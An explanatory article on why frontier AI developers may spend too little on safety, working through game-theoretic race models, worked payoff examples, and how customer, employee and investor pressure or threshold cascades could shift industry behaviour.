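# How AI developers coordinate on safety spending, and how customers, staff and investors press them

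## Why an AI developer may spend too little on safety

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer's safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time it devotes to making its models safe. A persistent worry is that this investment is too low, even by the developers' own standards. A company that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers and researchers to one that does not, so each has a reason to do less than it would without competitors. Between 2023 and 2026, developers tried several times to overcome this problem by acting together, and their customers, employees and investors tried to push them to do more.

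### Shared benefits, private costs

To make a model safer, a developer strips dangerous material out of its training data, has people and programs attack the model to find its weak points, trains it to refuse harmful requests, and filters what users type and what the model answers. Filters need extra computing power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks. Delaying a release, or abandoning a project that misses a high bar of safety, may cost the most, though it may not appear in a safety budget. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, count a willingness to take these steps as part of developing AI responsibly.

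Delay hurts a developer if being first brings an advantage. The leader can lock in users who find switching a nuisance, and can get chips, data and researchers before they run short. Askell and colleagues concede that the advantage may be small. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn more about the market before they commit, and some business scholars think this is often the better position. So the argument applies only if going first brings at least a moderate advantage. Developers have the same reason to hurry in a race with no end point, where they compete simply to stay ahead, as long as the leaders are close together.

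A developer pays for its own safety work, but much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose one developer finds a reliable way to stop models from helping people build biological weapons. Everyone is safer, including its rivals' customers and people who have never used AI. Economists call this a public good: the supplier cannot exclude anyone from it, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may supply too little AI safety because each company pays its own costs but cannot capture the whole benefit. Companies are therefore tempted to free ride, which means enjoying what others pay for while paying little or nothing themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases where people ought to contribute resources from cases where they ought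 to hold back, as with pollution. Safety investment involves both, since developers contribute by paying for tests and hold back by postponing launches, and a rival can free ride on either.

Not all safety is a public good, however. If a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings, the agency suffers, so it will pay for a better chatbot. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling access to several competing firms that bear the cost of accidents. Competition generally pushes those firms to invest *more* in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the provider may invest too little because it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. Whether competition harms safety therefore depends a lot on who bears the cost of accidents. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, where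 the gap between the benefit of safety and what the provider recovers should be larger because most victims would never have been customers of the provider or the firms.

### Why the usual incentives are weaker for AI

Buyers, courts and regulators keep most products tolerably safe. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short version of the argument that Askell and Brundage wrote with their colleague Jack Clark, gives the example that few people would pay much for a car without working brakes. Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that buyers, courts and regulators already make companies in older industries bear more of the cost of their failures. Askell and colleagues expect all three to be weaker for AI.

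Customers of an AI company can't easily check how safe its models are, much as an airline passenger cannot inspect the aircraft's software. They could wait to see which models cause accidents, but this is a poor method if the accidents are irreversible. The developers themselves may not know how risky a model is, since nobody can fully explain the decisions of a large neural network. The buyer is also often not the person at risk. For example, when a court buys software that scores defendants before trial, the defendants are the ones harmed by the software's errors.

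Liability law ought to help these third parties, but a company can only pay out what it has, so it will give too little weight to a disaster whose damages would exceed its assets. Fault is also hard to prove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes harms that victims can rarely trace to a particular design choice, with responsibility spread over the model's developer, the builders of applications, the businesses that deploy them and the users. Financial strain may make this worse, because a company that might fail within a few years has little reason to fear lawsuits that would come later. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to AI start-ups with large revenues but enormous losses, whose managers probably feel pressure to survive as well as to dominate the market.

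Askell and colleagues wrote when few laws were aimed at AI. They doubted that regilators would understand the technology well enough to write good rules, and expected companies to relocate if one country became too strict. This is now the most outdated part of their argument. The European Union's AI Act sets safety and transparency requirements for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 requires transparency about safety policies and incidents. But in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged it too early to tell how such laws would affect actual risks.

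Rapid progress weakens all of these incentives. If one model puts a company years ahead of its competitors, customers and courts may respond too late to influence its behavior.

Askell and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit, though they say they do not believe this. The people in a company have other motives, such as not wanting to hurt anyone, and these mostly push towards more care. But even a firm that wants to be careful may fear paying for safety when its rivals do not, so it has good reason to want a rule that binds them too. Microsoft, for example, publicly worried about the misuse of facial recognition and asked for regulation that would make *all* companies invest in safeguards.

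### Two firms, careful or fast

The table illustrates this difficulty with two firms developing similar models. Each firm can be careful, investing as much in safety as it would like the whole industry to invest, or fast, investing less. The first number in each cell is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's. A payoff covers everything the firm cares about, including reputation and conscience.

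| | Firm B careful | Firm B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Firm B is careful, Firm A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being fast. A does better by being fast in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both go fast and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by being careful. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Game theorists call this version the prisoner's dilemma.

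A will go fast even if it is certain that B will be careful. Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*. A's expected payoff from being careful is then 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and its expected payoff from going fast is 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Going fast is therefore better by exactly 1, whatever *p* is.

Safety work would probably decline in steps. One firm trims its safety work and improves its position, the others trim theirs to catch up, and all of them end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier models. Askell and colleagues think this race to the bottom could in principle continue until winning is worth very little.

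Underspending on safety is a collective action problem that hurts the public as well as the firms. A price war is also a collective action problem, but it benefits customers, and antitrust law exists partly to stop firms from agreeing to end it. Two AI developers can agree on a minimum amount of testing and still compete on everything else.

Askell and colleagues call it an open question whether AI development will produce a collective action problem, and how bad it would be. They warn that their own two-by-two game is crude. Real firms can be more or less careful, may cut corners without intending to, and cannot always tell whether a rival has kept its word. They also interact repeatedly, so a firm can punish a rival next year for what it did this year. A single-round game is therefore too pessimistic, unless progress is so rapid that one round settles everything. Economists have built fuller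 models of such races, and by November 2026 *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) could describe competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism.

### Five ways to make cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues list five factors that favour cooperation. One concerns belief, and the other four each correspond to a number in the table. The examples follow OpenAI's short version.

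| Factor | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A firm thinks it likelier that its rival will be careful | A developer publishes how much it puts into safety |
| Shared upside | The 3 rises | Fraud and risk specialists from different companies trade methods at joint events |
| Low exposure | The 1 rises | EU rules keep lead-soldered electronics out, so a maker that switches to lead-free solder has little to fear from one that does not |
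| Low advantage | The 4 falls | A company that departs from the USB standard ends up with a plug that fits hardly anything |
| Shared downside | The 2 falls | After the Three Mile Island reactor accident, the American nuclear industry created its own inspectorate, INPO |

INPO has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the equivalent scheme in the chemical industry. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator backs INPO and can impose sanctions. If so, INPO's example is less encouraging for industries that hope to do without a regulator.

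The factors also work in reverse. When two leaders are nearly level, a little extra speed can put one in front, so the 4 grows. And if one firm thinks the risks are small, its more cautious rivals will expect it to go fast and will see less point in holding back.

### When customers and staff can leave

People who deal with a firm can change its payoffs in two ways, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice in a 1970 book. Exit means leaving, as when a customer cancels, an employee resigns or an investor sells. Voice means pressing the company from inside, by complaint, petition or vote. Hirschman at first assumed that exit took almost no effort and that voice was a chore. A later essay with the same title as the book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman 1980), revised this for matters of public interest, where some people find protest rewarding in itself. For example,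 buyers switch to another maker if a car is ugly but complain if it is unsafe. Shareholders had long followed the Wall Street rule of selling if they disliked the management, but around 1970, when campaigners raised pollution and racial discrimination, large universities began to press the companies they part-owned instead of selling their shares. Voice also gives the firm more information, since a customer who leaves silently does not explain why.

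Exit is the easier of the two to add to the table. Suppose that when one firm is fast and the other careful, some of the fast firm's customers and staff leave in disgust. The fast firm's payoff then falls from 4 to 2.5, and everything else stays the same.

| | Firm B careful | Firm B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **Firm A fast** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by being careful if B is careful (3 against 2.5), but still does better by being fast if B is fast (2 against 1). Both-careful and both-fast are therefore stable, because neither firm gains by switching on its own. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to.

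A's choice now depends on how likely it thinks the other firm is to be careful. Being careful still gives A an expected 1 + 2*p*, while being fast gives 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*, so being careful is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. At even odds A still goes fast, so an industry that starts out fast can stay that way even though every firm would prefer that all of them were careful. The stag hunt is still the easier problem, because any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, as Askell and colleagues note, but the reverse does not hold. A credible promise or an outside inspection could be enough in the stag hunt, though neither would help in the prisoner's dilemma.

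The number of departures matters too. If they only reduced the fast firm's payoff from 4 to 3.5, the firm would lose money, but going fast would still be its best choice. The payoff has to fall below 3 before the firm changes its behaviour. That may take many departures, and some people will leave only once enough others have.

Customers also need a better firm to switch to. When both firms are fast, a customer who leaves one can switch only to the other. Hirschman described how dissatisfied customers circulate among equally bad suppliers, with each supplier gaining new customers as fast as it loses old ones. Each firm's payoff therefore stays at 2. Customers could give up AI altogether, but a firm would gain by being careful alone only if they cut that payoff to below 1.

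A careful rival changes this, and the table probably understates by how much, because it leaves the careful firm's payoff at 1 even though some of the departing customers and engineers would join that firm. If they raised its payoff to 1.5, each firm would need only slightly better than even odds that the other would be careful before choosing to be careful itself. If they raised it above 2, being careful would be the best choice whatever the other firm did. This assumes that customers can tell which firm is careful. They mostly cannot inspect the models, so a firm that only looks careful may benefit just as much.

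Voice does not require a slower rival to move to, so employees can petition a firm even when all its competitors are just as fast. But a change at that firm alone would lower its payoff from 2 to 1, so management has an obvious reason to refuse. If the staff of both firms succeed together, each firm's payoff rises from 2 to 3.

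## What formal models say about racing and restraint

Together, four models cover three situations that a two-by-two table cannot show: a third firm entering, one firm learning how far another has got, and firms slowing down and speeding up again as they watch each other. Competition makes AI less safe in some of these models, but not in all of them. The numbers in them are illustrations, not estimates of real risks.

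### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the oldest of the four, models several teams racing to build the first true AI, which they expect to be so powerful that only the first one matters. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum *μ*. Each team chooses its safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

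A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by *εse*/*μ*. But the cut also makes the team more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the two effects are equal, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team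 can do better by changing its choice alone. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so its own recklessness is less likely to do harm and it has less reason to be careful.

The table gives the probability of disaster when enmity is 1 and *μ* is 2. At this value of *μ*, a team that drops all its precautions gains points equal to half the range of capability.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
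| No team knows any capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows them all | 42% | 67% |

As expected, danger rises with the number of teams and falls as enmity between them decreases. Surprisingly, it also rises when capabilities are public, because the leading team then knows exactly how safe it can be and still win. At the highest enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 would let it be completely safe.

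Adding teams can lower or raise the risk, depending on what teams know about each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *μ* at 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. If capabilities are public, the same change raises it from 10% to 22%, because the top two teams are more likely to be close in capability.

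### What rivals should know about each other

The result on knowledge, which counts against AI developers being more open, depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model and has two states race for a dangerous military technology. It defines a race as decisive if a small lead in performance is likely to win it. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is the extreme case, where any lead is enough.

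Learning a rival's position can make a race safer or more dangerous. Two states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of where each side stands is more dangerous than private knowledge in highly decisive races, but safer in all others.

In both models the players choose once and never respond to each other. If they can respond, openness has a further advantage. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that watch each other and can stop for good at any time. If they see each other perfectly, they will not race forever. If what they see is very noisy, news that one firm has stopped reaches the other too slowly for it to stop in return, and both may race until disaster. When each firm has little confidence that the other is rational, every equilibrium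 ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of confidence, the firms might either stop at once or race to the end.

These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. A firm that learns its rival's position in the race may be tempted to cut corners, while a firm that can observe its rival's conduct can show restraint when the rival does.

### Does a larger field make the race more dangerous?

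*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on the number of competitors. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm splits limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of being first, which is worth a great deal. Safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt every firm, including those that did not cause it.

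As the number of firms grows, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. The extra risk therefore comes from how firms divide their resources.

There is also a critical number of firms below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, the expected value of AGI is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that withdrew would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This may help explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation while building it as fast as they can.

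The critical number also matters for policy. Giving each firm more resources, such as chips, always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can still lower the risk of catastrophe, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but with many firms it raises the risk. A limit on chips could therefore make catastrophe more likely in an industry with few firms.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors a year earlier. In that model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and the risk of catastrophe depends only on the most reckless player. A player that restricts its technology less than the others raises the risk by the same amount however many others there are, but its chance of winning improves less when there are more players. The improvement is proportional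 to (*N* − 1)/*N*² for *N* players, which is 0.25 for two and 0.16 for five. Two competitors are therefore the worst case, at least if they value winning much less than they fear catastrophe.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is closer to the 2026 result. It models how much of their computing power labs choose to put into making AI more capable during the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. The model assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe with three labs, a figure taken from a published scenario, and the resulting probability is 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five. Making the contest half as decisive reduces the risk with three labs from 75% to 49%, which fits the finding of Emery-Xu and colleagues that decisive races are usually more dangerous.

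These figures assume that a new lab adds to the industry's total hazard only if the labs speed up. If each lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, labs may slow down as their number grows, though total risk still rises in every case the paper calculates. Most of the models suggest that an industry of four frontier developers would be safer with three, but they do not settle the question, because the answer depends on whose mistakes cause the catastrophe.

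The models also differ over what one cautious firm can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company can credibly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, however, when one of *N* evenly matched labs slows down slightly, the others follow only if the prize for winning is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a lab would be worth without it. That is 3 times for three labs and 15 times for five. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. In the model with three labs, a rule binding all of them would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, while restraint by one lab would achieve much less.

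### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. It is a more common proposal than a permanent stop, which few people want. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study when two profit-seeking firms would pace themselves without a government forcing them to.

At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds one unit. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is above the threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard, *λ*, is the yearly rate of disaster during that time. A hazard of 0.10 means a chance of about 9.5% in any one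 year.

A firm's profit grows at the rate *α* for each unit of capability it adds and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* for each unit its rival adds. The firms discount future profits at the rate *r*. If both pace, they advance together at speed *g* and stay on the threshold, where the risk is zero.

When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not. When it is high, the reverse is true. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria.

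### A worked example

In this example, *g* = 0.5, *α* = 0.3, *β* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.25, and the hazard does not depend on how far the leading firm is above the threshold. Two firms start exactly on the threshold, and each earns a profit of 1 a year.

If both race, each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β*, or 0.2 a year. If both pace, they move at half the speed and profit grows at 0.1. With a discount rate of 0.25, pacing is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.1), or 6.67, to each firm. Racing brings faster growth, but a disaster may end it, at a rate of *λ* a year, so racing is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.2 + *λ*). The two are equal when *λ* is 0.10, and above that both firms are better off pacing. In general, both do better by pacing when *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the profit growth each gives up when both slow down.

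This condition compares what the firms would earn if they moved together. The prisoner's dilemma shows that a firm might not choose to pace even if all of them would earn more by pacing together. Fudenberg and Koh derive two equilibrium cutoffs for that choice.

The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which also happens to be 0.10. A firm that breaks away and races faces the same risk as if both were racing, because the risk depends only on the more capable firm. It also earns at least as much as if both were racing, because its rival is no further ahead. So if firms do better when both race than when both pace, either can gain by breaking away, and permanent pacing cannot last. Above the cutoff, the prospect of setting off a race deters either firm from breaking away.

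The upper cutoff for the hazard *λ* is (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 0.15. It applies to a firm with a small lead whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold for a while, it avoids the hazard but gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. The formula has no *β* because the rival does not slow down in return. When *λ* is above 0.15, the leader gains by slowing anyway, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

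| Yearly hazard | Value of both pacing | Value of both racing | Chance of disaster within ten years if both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.67 | 10 | 39% | Racing |
| 0.12 | 6.67 | 5.88 | 70% | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 6.67 | 4 | 86% | Pacing |

The middle row is an assurance game, in which both firms prefer pacing but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. The cutoffs assume that firms' strategies depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold. If firms can also respond to what happened earlier, permanent pacing is still impossible below 0.10. But Fudenberg and Koh's proof that endless racing is then the *only* outcome also requires *r* + *λ* to exceed (*α*² + *β*²)/(*α* − *β*). In the example, that expression equals 0.5, and *r* + *λ* does not exceed it.

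The firms in this example would rather race at a hazard of 0.09, even though a disaster would then be more likely than not within eight years. They count a disaster only as the loss of their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered the harm to everyone else. Pacing therefore has to meet a much stricter condition to benefit the firms than to benefit the public.

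The model also implies that making racing somewhat safer can backfire. Suppose two firms are pacing when racing would carry a hazard of 0.12, and a new safeguard reduces that hazard to 0.09. Pacing is no longer an equilibrium, so firms that were running no risk start racing and face a 59% chance of disaster within ten years. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms lose less by keeping to the threshold. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.06.

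In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs also offset part of a safety gain by speeding up. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk falls from 75% to 66%. It would have fallen to 63% if the labs had kept to their old speed.

Firms that start above the threshold have to pause until safety work catches up, and they bear some risk while they wait. At a hazard of 0.12, two equally advanced firms would accept a pause of up to about seven months, but would race if safety work needed longer than that. At a hazard of 0.20, they would wait up to about two years. So even where pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, firms that have gone too far ahead of safety work will not return to pacing.

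The pacing equilibrium requires a leading firm to be willing to lose its lead. A leader on the threshold keeps to the threshold's speed while its rival races to catch up, and the two pace together only after that. At a hazard of 0.12, the leader would accept this if its rival needed no more than about three years to catch up. A leader with a bigger advantage would do better to race.

### Hidden models

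Developers often have internal models that outsiders know little about, but the analysis so far assumes that each firm can see how capable the other is. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay, *L*, between developing a model and releasing it. During the delay, the model is hidden from the rival, earns no money and creates no risk.

A firm can now race in secret for *L* years before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). The rival can race in return, but it cannot close the gap because both firms have the same top speed. A longer delay therefore makes cheating more attractive.

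How much the delay matters depends on the hazard. In the worked example, firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.12 if the delay is no longer than 3.2 years. At 0.105, just above the lower cutoff, the limit is only about eight months. Above 0.15 there is no limit, because firms would keep to the threshold even without the threat. Secrecy is most harmful when pacing is only slightly better for the firms than racing. An embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access to a developer) could shorten the delay.

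The assumption that an unreleased model is harmless is doubtful, because a developer may use the model in its own research. If hidden models are dangerous too, a firm that cheats by racing in secret would put itself at risk sooner, which should discourage cheating a little. But its rival and everyone else would also be in danger before they knew of it.

### When competition raises safety spending

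The three models of racing treat safety as something that holds a firm back, but in Tsoy's model it helps a firm to sell. An AI provider sells access to its AI system to competing businesses. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each business over the fee. Each business then adds safety training of its own and decides how much to produce. More training data reduces accidents, with diminishing returns, and each business suffers reputational damage or penalties for its accidents.

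A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking sales from its competitors. In a hypothetical market with two firms, extra safety training costs 24 and lowers a firm's cost per unit, including accidents, from 0.4 to 0.3. If the market size is 1,000 and the products are halfway between unrelated and identical, the model's profit formula gives the following results, with Firm A's profit first.

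| | Firm B invests | Firm B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A invests** | 54.4, 54.4 | 62.0, 51.4 |
| **Firm A does not** | 51.4, 62.0 | 57.6, 57.6 |

Each firm does better by investing in safety, whatever the other does, but when both invest, each ends up with 54.4 instead of the 57.6 it would get if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm is tempted to be *more* careful. Customers gain from the firms' competition, as they would in a price war.

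The provider may still spend too little. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety raises investment, whether it applies to the provider or to the businesses. A very strict minimum also lowers profits, which might slow AI adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

### Why the models disagree about competition

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competition draws effort away from safety, but Tsoy finds that it can increase safety spending. The findings differ mainly because of which firms are harmed when AI fails. A travel agency with a bad chatbot loses business to other agencies, while an AI catastrophe that ruins everyone hurts a careful firm as much as a reckless one and leaves it with no advantage.

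The two models also make different assumptions about what a developer loses by investing in safety. In the AGI race, resources used for safety can't be used for speed, and whoever arrives first gets the reward. In Tsoy's model, businesses can buy more safety training without making their chatbots less useful, and a firm that falls slightly behind loses only some sales. Competition would probably look much less benign if safety training made chatbots refuse many harmless requests, or if the safest business arrived a year late in a market that rewards the first.

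The disagreement is also smaller than it appears. Frontier developers resemble Tsoy's provider more than they resemble the travel agencies, and the provider is the one that may spend too little. The main version of the model has only one provider, so it cannot show whether competition between providers would correct this.

Both results could hold for the same company. A developer might spend heavily to stop its chatbot from insulting people, because customers notice and can switch. It might still spend too little on preventing a catastrophe that no customer could trace to the company in time. If so, a rising safety budget would be weak evidence that competition is working, unless one knew which risks the money was for.

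### What the models leave out

None of the four models follows several unequal firms as they respond to each other over time. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams differ in capability but choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's model lets firms respond but includes only two. Differences between firms could matter a lot. In Polborn's earlier model, players who value winning differently all choose the same level of restrictions, because anyone stricter than the loosest player gives up a chance of winning without making the world safer. That level depends only on the player who most wants to win. If real developers are at all like this, persuading the most cautious ones to become more cautious would achieve little.

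The models also mostly leave out states. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider a public AGI project that puts safety first, and find that it could encourage private firms to be more careful. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But states may be hostile to each other in ways that firms are not. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a state that is behind in a race for a risky technology. If that state is not very capable, or the two sides are only moderately hostile, it holds off using the technology unless it catches up with the leader. Firms in two hostile countries might want to pace, but their governments might not let them.

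Finally, each firm in these models is a single decision-maker. Nobody inside it can resign, sign a petition or vote against the management, and only Tsoy's model has customers who can switch to another firm. Lowering *α* in the worked example roughly approximates such pressure, since a firm whose customers and recruits object to racing would profit less from extra capability. If *α* fell from 0.3 to 0.25, the cutoffs would fall from 0.10 to 0.075 and from 0.15 to 0.125, and firms would hold back at lower levels of risk. This approximation is crude because it also reduces the reward for careful progress and treats the pressure as fixed, however many people have already left.

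## How a few switches can change what a whole industry does

In the two-firm stag hunt, a firm is careful only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. If ten identical firms played the same game and each cared about the average behaviour of the other nine, each would wait for at least seven others to be careful, and nobody would go first. Real firms differ, though, and some will move sooner than others, so a change at one firm can decide what all the others do.

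### Ten developers and one gap

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines a crowd that might riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must join before the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks for that person. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot even if no one else does, while someone who fears arrest may wait for 80% of the crowd. Granovetter meant the model to cover any choice between two options where people care how many others choose each, such as whether to go on strike or adopt an invention. It also fits the choice of whether to adopt a safety practice, such as letting outsiders test an AI model before its release.

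Suppose ten developers, A to J, are considering such a practice. A's threshold is 0, B's is 1, C's is 2, and so on up to 9 for J. A adopts the practice alone. B was waiting for one adopter, so it follows. C sees two adopters and follows too, and the process continues until all ten have adopted.

If B's threshold rises from 1 to 2, perhaps because B has an impatient new investor, A still adopts, but every other developer is waiting for at least two adopters and sees only one. Adoption stops at one firm, although the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. If the gap were at a higher threshold, more firms would adopt before adoption stopped.

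| Change to the thresholds | Developers that adopt |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| J's rises from 9 to 10 | 9 |
| F's rises from 5 to 6 | 5 |
| B's rises from 1 to 2 | 1 |
| A's rises from 0 to 1 | 0 |

After B's threshold rose, eight of the nine developers other than A were exactly as willing to adopt as they had been when everyone adopted. Someone looking at the industry would probably conclude that A had principles and the other nine did not care, which is the kind of inference Granovetter warns against. He also shows that the outcome can change drastically while the average threshold stays the same. In a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, about six people riot if the standard deviation is just below 12.2, and nearly everyone does if it is just above.

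### Restarting the chain, or reversing it

A large customer could restart the chain by telling B that it will buy only from developers that have adopted the practice. A few researchers whom B badly wants to hire could do the same by refusing to join unless B adopts it. If the pressure lowers B's threshold back to 1, B adopts, then C, then the rest. The customer can stop pressing B once C adopts, because two other developers will then have adopted the practice and B would keep it anyway.

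Any second adopter, even J, would restart the chain. But J would otherwise wait for nine others to adopt first, so getting it to switch would probably take much more pressure. Campaigners may therefore achieve most by pressing the developer that is already closest to switching, which isn't necessarily the largest or the most reckless.

Developers may also pay more attention to some rivals than to others. Granovetter considers a crowd in which friends count double. A person with a threshold of 50% sees 48 of 100 people rioting and would normally stay out, but joins because 15 of his 20 friends are among them. If the other developers counted A double because it was the market leader, A alone would move B and C. If they ignored A because it was small, even the original chain would stop at A.

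The same process can run backwards. Suppose all ten developers in the original chain have adopted the practice and A drops it for good. Each of the remaining nine now has only eight others doing the same, which is too few for J, so J drops out too. That leaves too few for I, and so on until nobody is left. If F had dropped out instead, G, H, I and J would have followed, but A to E would have kept the practice. The pioneer may seem the least likely to give up, but its exit would do the most damage. This assumes that developers abandon a practice as readily as they adopt it. A developer that has already hired the testers and told its customers about them might keep the practice for longer.

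With B's threshold at 2, the industry can settle at one adopter or at ten, depending on where it starts. The economist Thomas Schelling studied similar models at about the same time and also found that they can have several stable outcomes, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*.

### When no number of adopters is enough

A few switches don't change the industry in a prisoner's dilemma, where a developer will not be careful even if all nine others are. If a customer forces one developer to be careful, nobody follows, and that developer speeds up again once the customer loses interest. Granovetter considers his model of little interest when most thresholds are 0% or 100%, because people are then not reacting to each other.

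If enough customers and staff left, the dilemma could still become a stag hunt. But that requires a lasting threat against every developer, whereas a chain of switches can be started by pressing the right developer once.

Developers probably copy some safety practices from each other more readily than others. Publishing a safety policy is easy, and a developer may be embarrassed to be the only one without a policy. Delaying releases is harder, because if nine developers postponed their next models by six months, the tenth might gain a great deal by releasing on schedule.

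### An experiment with committed minorities

Thresholds are hard to measure before people act, so it is hard to predict how many early adopters a real group needs. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) created groups in which they could control that number. They recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs. Both partners saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't, then moved on to new partners.

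Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who pushed a different one. The ten groups formed five pairs, and in each pair confederates made up less than 25% of one group and between 25% and 31% of the other. By the end, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name in the groups with fewer confederates, compared with between 72% and 100% in the groups with more. One pair showed this contrast even though its two groups differed by a single confederate.

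Most subjects behaved as if they chose the name that would have paid best over roughly their last dozen rounds. Someone following this rule who happens to meet several confederates in a short time will switch to the new name, adding to the number of people who use it. When the minority is too small, these converts mostly meet people who use the old name, so they switch back.

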